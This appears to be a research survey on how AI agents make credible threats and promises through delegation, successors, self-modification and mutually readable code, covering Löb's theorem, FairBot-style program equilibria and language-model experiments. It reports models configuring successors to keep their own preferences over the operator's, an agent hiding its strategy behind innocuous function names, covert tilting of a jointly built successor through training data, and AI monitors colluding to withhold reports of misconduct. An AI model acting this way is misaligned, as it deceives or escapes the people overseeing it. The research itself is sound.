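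Hidden contracts are much less useful. If Threatener can't see how tough Target's delegate is, that toughness can't discourage Threatener from binding itself, and a tough delegate only leads Threatener to carry out the harm. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that hidden contracts leave a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged, provided everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of motivating a delegate and that principal and delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. A hidden contract can't influence the other side, so the principal does best with one that makes the delegate respond as the principal would want.

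Threats can still work, because the threat game also has a Nash equilibrium in which Target gives in. A hidden delegate can sustain that equilibrium if Target expects the delegate to be tough, but Target may instead expect a soft delegate and refuse.

The decision to hire a delegate may itself reveal what kind of contract the delegate has. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example from an Ultimatum Game in which the proposer can offer either $1 or $5 out of $6. The responder would accept $1 if it played for itself. It can instead hire a delegate, and the proposer sees the hiring but not the contract. A tough contract pays the delegate for rejecting the low offer, and a weak one pays it for accepting. The proposer makes the low offer only if it thinks the probability of a weak contract is above 1/5. But a responder would gain nothing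 by paying for a weak delegate, since it could accept the low offer itself for free. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that the proposer should infer a tough contract and offer $5.

That inference is weaker for AI systems that build successors for ordinary reasons, such as speed or lower running costs. Target would learn little from Threatener replacing itself with a newer model. Fershtman and Kalai add in *Unobserved Delegation* (1997) that the value of hidden delegation depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the game might repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

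Slightly unreliable observation causes a different problem, which Bagwell (1995) identified in *Commitment and Observability in Games*. Suppose building a tough delegate reduces Threatener's payoff by 0.1, and Target receives a report about the delegate that is right 99% of the time. If Target is certain that Threatener has built the tough delegate, it will treat any report of a soft one as a mistake and give in anyway. But then Threatener could gain 0.1 by not building it. There is therefore no equilibrium in which Threatener is certain to build the tough delegate. In the only equilibrium without randomising, Threatener builds nothing and Target refuses.

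Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomised plans. The example also has an equilibrium in which Threatener builds the tough delegate 99% of the time. Target always gives in when the report indicates a tough delegate, and gives in about 97% of the time when it indicates a soft one. Target's occasional refusals are just enough to make building the tough delegate worthwhile, and Threatener gets an average of about 3.90, almost exactly what it would get with perfect observation. Small observation errors therefore do not necessarily destroy commitment. But the equilibrium without a threat remains, and the parties might play that one instead.

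### Renegotiation in private

Even if Target has seen a contract, Threatener and its delegate can change it later. Suppose Threatener has agreed to pay its delegate 2 for carrying out the threat if Target refuses. If Target refuses and the delegate does the harm, Threatener gets −1 − 2 = −3 and the delegate gets 2. If Threatener instead pays the delegate 2.5 to back down, Threatener gets −2.5 and the delegate gets 2.5. Both prefer this, so Target can expect them to agree on it and has no reason to give in. As Gerratana and Koçkesen explain, a contract creates commitment only by requiring an act that would be wasteful if the occasion arose. If the parties can renegotiate without friction at that point, only the subgame perfect outcomes of the original game remain possible.

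An AI delegate that valued punishment for its own sake would be harder to buy off than one that punished for money. If carrying out the threat is worth 2 to the delegate, Threatener would have to pay more than 2 to avoid a loss of 1. But Threatener wouldn't need to bargain with a delegate that it could switch off or retrain.

Friction in renegotiation can restore some of the commitment. In one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, a player gets 1 by accepting a low offer and 3 by accepting a high one. Before the offer arrives, the player signs a contract that makes it pay a third party 1 more if it accepts the offer than if it rejects it. The player then loses nothing by rejecting a low offer, so the other side makes a high one. After a low offer, the player and the third party could share a gain of 1 by changing the contract. But the third party can't see the offer, and a player with a high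 offer would ask for the same discount, so the third party refuses to renegotiate. In a second example, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the same friction doesn't protect the commitment.

*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies contracts that principals announce publicly and can then renegotiate in secret with agents who have private information. Whether the announcement still affects the other side depends on how each agent's best action changes with the other's, and on whether the opponent's actions help or hurt the principal. So a public announcement has some value in certain games, but Target can't assume the announced contract is still in force.

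Quietly retraining a delegate or sending it a private message would be the AI equivalent of secret renegotiation. To be believed, Threatener may have to show that it can no longer retrain or contact its delegate, but then it can't call off a threat that turns out to be based on a mistake.

### Commitments that cover helpers and successors

An agent has not really bound itself if it can still build an unbound helper. Suppose Target deletes its own ability to give in. It could still write a small program that has access to its 10 units and hands over 4 as soon as the harm becomes certain. If Threatener suspects that such a program exists, it has a reason to make the threat. Similarly, an agent that has promised not to attack could build another that has made no such promise.

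To close this loophole, a commitment must restrict what the agent builds. It could forbid building any agent that doesn't follow the same commitment, including this rule. Each generation then passes the rule to the next. But the parties also have to decide which systems the rule covers, and for AI systems the boundary is unclear.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) considers five things that a language model could mean by "I": its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The meaning determines which systems a promise such as "I will not attack" covers. A fine-tuned version of the model is covered if "I" means the model family, but not if it means the weights. An unrelated model that pursues the same goal is covered only if "I" means the goal. If the promise covered every system that the agent had influenced, the agent might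 break it by accident when a stranger trained a model on its published text.

What a model regards as itself can also affect how strong a threat is. Hao and Ho trained models to adopt each of these views of themselves and asked whether they would approve of being replaced by an identical deployment. The original models approved 47% of the time, models that identified with their goal 95%, and models that identified with their running process 11%. Deletion would be a weak threat against a model that regarded an existing copy as itself.

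A commitment can be lost at each handover from one generation to the next. Suppose Target thinks that each generation passes on a threat with probability 0.9, independently of the others. After six handovers, the threat survives with probability 0.53, so Target still gives in to a demand of 4. After seven, the probability is 0.48 and Target refuses. A promise that needs to be only 1/3 likely to hold, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with turns, remains believable for ten handovers.

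### A successor built by both sides

Two agents could also build a single successor together and hand control to it. This is sometimes called a "value handshake". Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes it as building a successor whose goal is to act according to a treaty.

A joint successor could avert the preventive war in Fearon's model, where B attacks because A will soon be strong and can't bind itself to keep sharing. If A and B hand their forces to a successor that gives B 60% of every prize, A never gets the chance to break its promise, and both do better than in a war. The successor could also hold a lottery for a prize that can't be divided, because the loser would have no forces left to contest the result.

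A related idea, which Leskelä traces to Wei Dai, is for agents to merge their utility functions by building a successor that maximises a weighted sum of them. Suppose A and B pool 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce either 1 unit of the good A wants or 1 unit of the good B wants. They know that one of the goods will soon take half as many resources to produce, and that it is equally likely to be either one. Under a treaty to divide the resources equally, the agent whose good became easier to produce would get 100 units of it and the other agent would get 50 units of theirs, so each would expect 75. A successor that gave the two utility functions equal weight would use all the resources to produce the easier good. One agent would get 200 units and the other would get nothing, so each would expect 100.

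If both care only about the average, they should prefer the merger. But the unlucky party will then want out, so the merger works only if neither has kept the means to back out. Each therefore has to verify that the successor has the agreed goal and that the other hasn't held back weapons, money or a copy of itself. Leskelä suggests that agents of similar ability who jointly build a system to check commitments could be fairly confident that none of them had secretly biased it. That confidence would be harder to justify if one builder were much more capable than the others.

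Clifton gives several reasons why such solutions might not be available when agents need them. AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design complete successors. Designing a transparent successor could take so long that an agent would fall dangerously behind its rivals. A very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on factors that can't be summarised, so that others could learn it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. Partial progress could make things worse, since agents whose threats are more credible may make more of them.

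### Why proof does not settle the matter

An agent needs some reason to trust a successor before building it. It can't check all of the successor's decisions in advance, because a more capable successor will think of things its builder has not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied this problem for agents that act only on what they can prove. They wanted such an agent to be able to approve a successor of the same design, which could approve another, and so on. They called this tiling, because the design repeats over time as tiles repeat across a floor.

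The difficulty they found is known as the Löbian obstacle. Weaver (2013) gives a simple version in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. A machine reasons in a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic, and is allowed to take some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine now knows that S proves A, but it needs A itself in order to act. To infer A from the report, it needs the principle "if S proves A, then A is true".

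Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system S can prove this principle only for sentences A that it can already prove. The argument rests on Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A".
2. Add "A is false" to S as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that S does not prove A.
3. If S does not prove A, adding "A is false" cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
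4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. This means that "A is false" contradicts S, so S proves A.

The machine therefore can't rely on its assistant's report. It has to obtain the whole proof and check it line by line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. The problem is worse for a successor. The builder would like to argue that whatever its successor does will be safe, because the successor will act only after proving an action safe. That argument relies on the principle for every action the successor might take, and the builder can't collect the proofs for all of them in advance.

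A builder can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system if the builder's own system includes an axiom stating that the weaker one is sound. But each successor's system must then be weaker than its builder's, so a line of agents that starts with five such layers of trust has none left after five handovers. The next section covers a cooperative use of Löb's theorem.

Another remedy is to let the machine act on a proof that A is provable, as well as on a proof of A. Weaver shows that this handles the assistant's report but fails in other cases. For instance, the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable". Both possibilities should permit the action, but the machine cannot act because it has proved neither one separately.

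Weaver's own solution adds the notion of an assertible sentence, meaning one that has a perfect rational justification. The new system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also drops the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the new system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or that such a sentence is assertible. A machine that treated assertibility as permission to act could therefore use its assistant's results. But its designers would have to build in that permission, since the machine has no general way to infer that a sentence is true from its being assertible.

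Later work has turned to probability, because Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch proofs that agents using updateless decision theory have no reason to modify themselves. In their first result, they assume that the agent chooses a complete policy at the start and that its expected payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. The agent then gains nothing by modifying itself, because an unmodified policy that produces the same behaviour does just as well.

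Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that fixes everything in advance never has to trust a later version to think for itself. They also consider an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, with no memory of the first press, and gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably presses red the other time, it presses red this time too. Their second theorem assumes that such failures don't occur, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable.

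The assumption that only behaviour matters is also doubtful in bargaining. If Target can see an edit but can't recognise the same disposition in an unedited agent, Threatener gains by making the edit. But bargaining seldom requires proof. Target gives in once it thinks the threat is likely enough to be carried out, so good statistical evidence about successors could persuade it.

### Whether models pass on their traits

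Developers often train new language models on text generated by older ones, and this can pass on the older models' traits even when the text seems unrelated to those traits. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect subliminal learning. In one experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before.

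Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher model to write insecure code, which made it misaligned more broadly. They then had it generate number sequences and removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. A student trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave about 8% misaligned answers, compared with less than 1% for controls.

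The teacher and student had to start from the same base model or from closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a teacher and student with identical initial weights. If the teacher takes one small training step towards a trait, and the student takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any data, the student will almost always move towards the trait too. Real training takes many steps, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from small image classifiers that the same mechanism still operates.

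A party that supplied training data for a joint successor might use this channel to tilt the successor towards its own goals, and the other party could read all the data without finding anything wrong. The other party could protect itself by insisting on an unrelated base model or by altering the data. Shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

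The channel also seems hard to control. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied models with public weights and found that the effect depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Transmission was weak when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that came before a question. In one test, training raised the rate at which a student named the wolf from 9% to 50%, but only to 13% when the researchers removed the instructions used in training. Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students often pick up related traits as well as the teacher's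 own.

Values that a model writes down for its later versions don't reliably last either. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and in 22 of 54 runs they dropped at least one of four core groups of values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and attention to uncertainty. Yet runs of the same model ended with more similar values than runs of different models did, and each model's final values were close to those it expressed without any rewriting. A written commitment may therefore last longer if it agrees with what the model already tends to do.

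AI agents can also deliberately give other models particular traits. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that AI agents had trained models to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy without making the models less capable. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. People had set the agents' goal in this research.

Hao and Ho fine-tuned five models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to, with no mention of preferences or intentions. They then told each model that it had developed a more capable successor and could decide how to configure it. In 96% of cases, the original models chose a successor that followed the human operator. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences configured the successor as a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases. In another scenario, where models could also adjust the successor's training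 data, 67% to 88% of the trained models' answers favoured their own view of the self.

The models made these forced choices in imagined situations, without tools or access to any weights. When following the operator was not an option, even the original models chose to keep their own preferences in the successor 98% of the time.

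## Agents that can read each other's code

An AI system can make a threat or promise credible by editing itself or building a successor, but only if the other side can tell what has changed. Software allows an unusually direct check, because one program can read another's complete source code before acting.

Game theorists use program games to study agents that can read each other's code. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players receive the original game's payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

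*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the older idea of making one's move depend on the other player's to Schelling's 1956 essay and to the "metagames" that Howard described in 1971. But such plans easily become circular. If two players each say "I will cooperate if you do", their plans don't determine whether either cooperates. A program avoids this when it responds to the fixed text of the other player's program instead of a decision that player has yet to make. McAfee (1984) and a different Howard (1988) each described such a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term program equilibrium.

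### Cooperating with an exact copy

The program that McAfee and Howard described, now often called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can make this comparison because a standard programming trick lets a program reproduce its own text.

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit CliqueBot. The two programs' texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player instead submits a program that always defects, the texts differ, so CliqueBot defects too and that player gets 1. A program that always cooperates gets 0. No other program earns more than 1 against CliqueBot, so neither player gains by switching. In the ordinary game, a player can switch to defection while the other goes on cooperating, but here the switch makes the other player's program defect too.

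Suppose one programmer adds a comment to CliqueBot, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The program behaves as before, but its text is different, so each program finds a mismatch and defects, and both players get 1. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses this example to show how fragile the equilibrium is, and adds that a version in C++ would defect against a version in Python. The players could list several acceptable programs, but the list would help only with programs they had thought of in advance.

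### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. It could find out by running the other program, but if each program starts by running the other, neither finishes. A later section covers ways around this.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so this system can express claims about what a program will do. As long as the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

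FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, defects against one that always defects, and cooperates with another FairBot. The last result is much less obvious than the first two. Each FairBot seems to wait for proof that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this case to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95% predicted defection after a few minutes of discussion.

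The reason is Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle to trust in the previous section but helps here. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of A, then A is true", it can also prove A. Two FairBots satisfy this condition because they cooperate if they find a proof that they will both cooperate.

Let X be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and Y the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". By design, X is true exactly when Y is provable, and Y is true exactly when X is provable. The argument then runs as follows:

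1. The formal system can verify from the code that if Y is provable then X is true, and that if X is provable then Y is true.
2. So it can prove that if X and Y are both provable, then both are true.
3. Any proof of the combined sentence "X and Y" yields a proof of X and a proof of Y.
4. The system can therefore prove "if 'X and Y' is provable, then 'X and Y' is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "X and Y".
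6. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

FairBot defects only when its search for a proof fails, and step 5 shows that the search succeeds. This rules out mutual defection, which looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation because two programs that found no proof would both defect.

Critch and colleagues give some intuition for why there is no infinite regress. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". If the agents verified it, they could also verify that they would cooperate, and that would make them cooperate. The sentence is therefore true. The agents can verify it by following this same argument, so they cooperate.

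Vladimir Slepnev first proved the result in an unpublished draft. The result holds even if the two programs share no text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do FairBots that search for proofs in different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

### A program that exploits the unconditional

FairBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot meets the second condition, but CooperateBot does not, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

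The DefectBot test needs a stronger formal system than Peano Arithmetic (PA). FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. But if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the false one that DefectBot will cooperate, and FairBot would cooperate. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot must therefore assume that PA is consistent, which Gödel showed PA cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot runs this test in PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate even with itself.

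The table gives the payoff to the program in each row when it meets the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot against these opponents, but it could against others. For example, someone could write a program that cooperates with FairBot but defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues looked for a general sense in which one code-reading program is best, and ran into several obstacles.

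### Programs with limited time

FairBot as described so far may search forever for a proof. Critch defines a version that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. When *k* is very small, this version defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than *k* characters.

Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for such programs. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with a budget of *k*, such as "the two programs cooperate". Suppose the system can prove that, for every *k*, *p*(*k*) is true if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. If *f*(*k*) grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of *k*, the system can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. The logarithm matters because writing *k* takes roughly that many characters. Two copies of the bounded FairBot therefore cooperate once their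 budgets are large enough. So do two different programs, if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

The theorem does not give a practical value for the threshold. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists the required budget as an open problem. Searching through every possible text in alphabetical order would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. In practice, agents might exchange a proof along with their code, so that they only have to check it.

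The result also does not require certainty about what each program will do. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least *q*. For large budgets, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or 0.90 when *q* is 0.95.

### When the benefit of the doubt leads to defection

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", which seems friendlier because it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. One might expect two CUPODs to cooperate, since neither would find proof that the other defects.

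Two CUPODs with large budgets defect against each other. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other will, so if there were a short proof of mutual defection, both would find it and defect. The formal system can verify this, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem then guarantees that such a proof exists, so both programs defect. In each case, the self-fulfilling argument favours the action for which the program requires proof, whichever action is its default.

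Critch and colleagues also draw a lesson for institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, each could defect because it expects the other to. Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should first consider adopting policies more like DUPOC's.

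*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled a question that earlier work had left open, proving that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever their shared budget. The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, and in the paper's formal system the same swap turns any valid proof into another of equal length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because no program can exploit it.

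In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, DUPOC gets 3 against itself and 5 against CUPOD, while CUPOD gets 0 against DUPOC and 1 against itself. If the players have large budgets and must choose between these two programs, DUPOC is the better choice whichever one the other player submits.

DUPOC may still fail to cooperate with a program that would cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everything except CUPOD. The program searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD, and against DUPOC it finds none, so it cooperates. To predict this, DUPOC must prove that a search as large as its own will fail, and that proof may not fit within its budget. Whether it fits is connected to an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be. So to get others to cooperate, an agent may need to cooperate for reasons they can easily verify.

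### How much these commitments can achieve

A folk theorem is a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. Usually, each player's payoff must still be individually rational, meaning at least as high as the player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games played once, in which the programs can read each other and can randomise independently while they run. Any individually rational payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently are the payoffs of some program equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each player submits a program that checks whether the other program's text is the agreed one. If it is, the program plays its part of the agreement. If not, it holds the other player down to the payoff that player could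 have guaranteed itself.

The agreement need not be fair. Suppose one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. The first player gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the second gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. This is an equilibrium because the first player would get at most 1 by submitting any other program. Outcomes that rest on extortion can be equilibria for the same reason, which a later section covers.

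Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) proved a stronger result for two players in *A Commitment Folk Theorem*. As Critch and colleagues explain, the programs in this model are deterministic, but players can choose at random which program to submit. Players can also decline to make their programs readable. The theorem covers every feasible and individually rational payoff, including those that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

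Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different places. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. Choosing the place by a shared coin toss would give each 1.5 on average. If they chose independently, with the same probability of picking their own favourite, each would average at most 0.75. They can reproduce the coin toss if each randomly submits one of two programs, labelled "heads" and "tails". The programs go to one place if the labels match and to the other if they differ. As long as one person picks each label with equal probability, the other can't change the odds by favouring a label.

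These theorems show which outcomes are possible, but not how two players come to choose the same one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof very brittle because they depend on matching program text.

Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibria can arise when players choose among eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. They found fully cooperative equilibria, fully defecting ones, and one in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18. They then simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common. With eight programs, every population ended in full cooperation, and with ten, 97.5% did. These results depend on which programs are available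 at the start, but they suggest that cooperation doesn't always require players to agree on a program's text beforehand.

### What language models do with visible code

Ordinary programs have been poor at analysing unfamiliar code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that programs in a 2013 tournament received their opponents' source code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly. Language models can read and write code, so researchers can now test how agents behave when their strategies are visible.

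In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. They used 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy was still 84.2%, so it did not rely on helpful names. GPT-4o mini was right 49.4% of the time when it answered at once and 80.1% when it reasoned step by step. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. These models are well behind today's, but an agent with 88% accuracy would still misjudge about one program in eight.

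In a second experiment, two agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play two games against each other, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and gain 1 point for each coin they collect, but if a player takes a coin of the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. The agents rewrote their programs over ten stages, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. Each agent saw the opponent's previous program before writing its own, and each program could read the opponent's current code while running.

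Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and some to use deception where it helped. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponents' methods. The deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead, as judged by GPT-4o. Yet they did not score much higher than their opponents.

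One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. Its instructions for writing the program were to hide this behind harmless-looking names and never to mention "simulation" or "look-ahead". The finished program did the calculation in a function called "score_after". A reader relying on the names could miss the trick but could still find it by tracing the calculation.

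The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage. Later, the agents mainly responded to what they had learned about each other, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple reciprocal strategies. The experiment is therefore partly a test of reputation. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate competition between the three types, the agents told only to maximise their score took over the population in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable.

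They also tested a looser version of CliqueBot, in which two agents running DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. Across ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. So language models can sometimes overcome the problem of the changed comment. But a test of similarity is easier to fool than a test of identity, and the experiment included no opponents that tried to fool it.

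Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read one agent's program and write the best reply to it. The model revised its reply using the scores and any error messages, and then the agents swapped roles. In three simple games where both players received the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best joint outcome. In one of these, they chose the actions that scored 11 each, although a mismatch could lose each of them 30. But in a grid world where two agents had to collect food together, average performance was unstable and fell in the later steps, though some attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.554.

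These agents had the same interests, so none had a reason to lie or break a promise. The model read the opponent's code while writing a program, but the finished program did not read it again, so its reply would stay the same if the opponent later switched programs. This method can therefore help agents coordinate, but it does not create the kind of conditional commitment that CliqueBot makes.

### Strategies written in plain language

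Glass replaces code with short written strategies. In its Open-Strategy Dictator Game, the dictator has 60 units and can either keep them all or split them equally with the recipient. A language model reads both strategies and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Each player's payoff is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the number of units they end up with. Sharing gives each player 3.43, while keeping everything gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient 0. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about five times as much.

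Glass ran a tournament in which each of nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 made all 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but not overly generous | 59.01 |
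| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

The other four strategies were also conditional, and all scored between Chivalry and Generous. Selfish did worst because only Generous shared with it. But if every player were Selfish, none could gain by changing strategy alone, so universal selfishness is an equilibrium here too.

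The results also show that conditional cooperators can conflict over whom to punish. The Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish players. Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous, so Chivalry and the coalition take from each other. In a simulation with strong selection for high scores, about 80% of starting populations ended with Mirror, the Cooperation coalition and another conditional strategy in equal shares. The other 20% ended with Chivalry and several strategies that shared with Generous. Both outcomes were almost fully cooperative, but agents that had committed to different punishment rules would waste some of what they could have shared.

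When two copies of Mirror meet, each shares if the other does, so mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with the strategy's text. Löb's theorem settles the corresponding case for two FairBots. Here the language model acting as judge settles it by choosing sharing, a result Glass attributes to the judge and not to the strategies. Because the judge also carries out each strategy as written, the tournament tests whether agents can make their intentions understood, but not whether they would stick to them.

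### From exact code to real systems

The theorems above all assume that each player reads the exact program that will act, and that nobody can change it afterwards. A deployed AI agent's behavior depends on its weights, scaffolding, instructions and whatever it reads while running, and its operator may be able to change any of these after an inspection. Lin and colleagues also argue that another agent cannot read a neural network's weights the way it can read source code, a problem that a later section examines.

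Duclaux and colleagues study what happens when programs have only partial information about each other. In their model, each program is given the probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs. They measure transparency from 0, where these probabilities reveal nothing about the opponent, to 1, where they identify it exactly. Each program also has a level of caution, which is how likely it must be that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew which program it was facing. It cooperates only when the probability is at least that high.

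Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With a caution level of 0.8 and information about how the programs behaved, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14. Programs that required certainty cooperated only with complete transparency. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about which proofs fit within their budgets, but they show that cooperation can occur without perfect inspection.

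That may be unwelcome when developers use one AI system to check another. If each system does better by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do, cooperating means colluding against the people who rely on the reports. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to control how much these systems can learn about each other.

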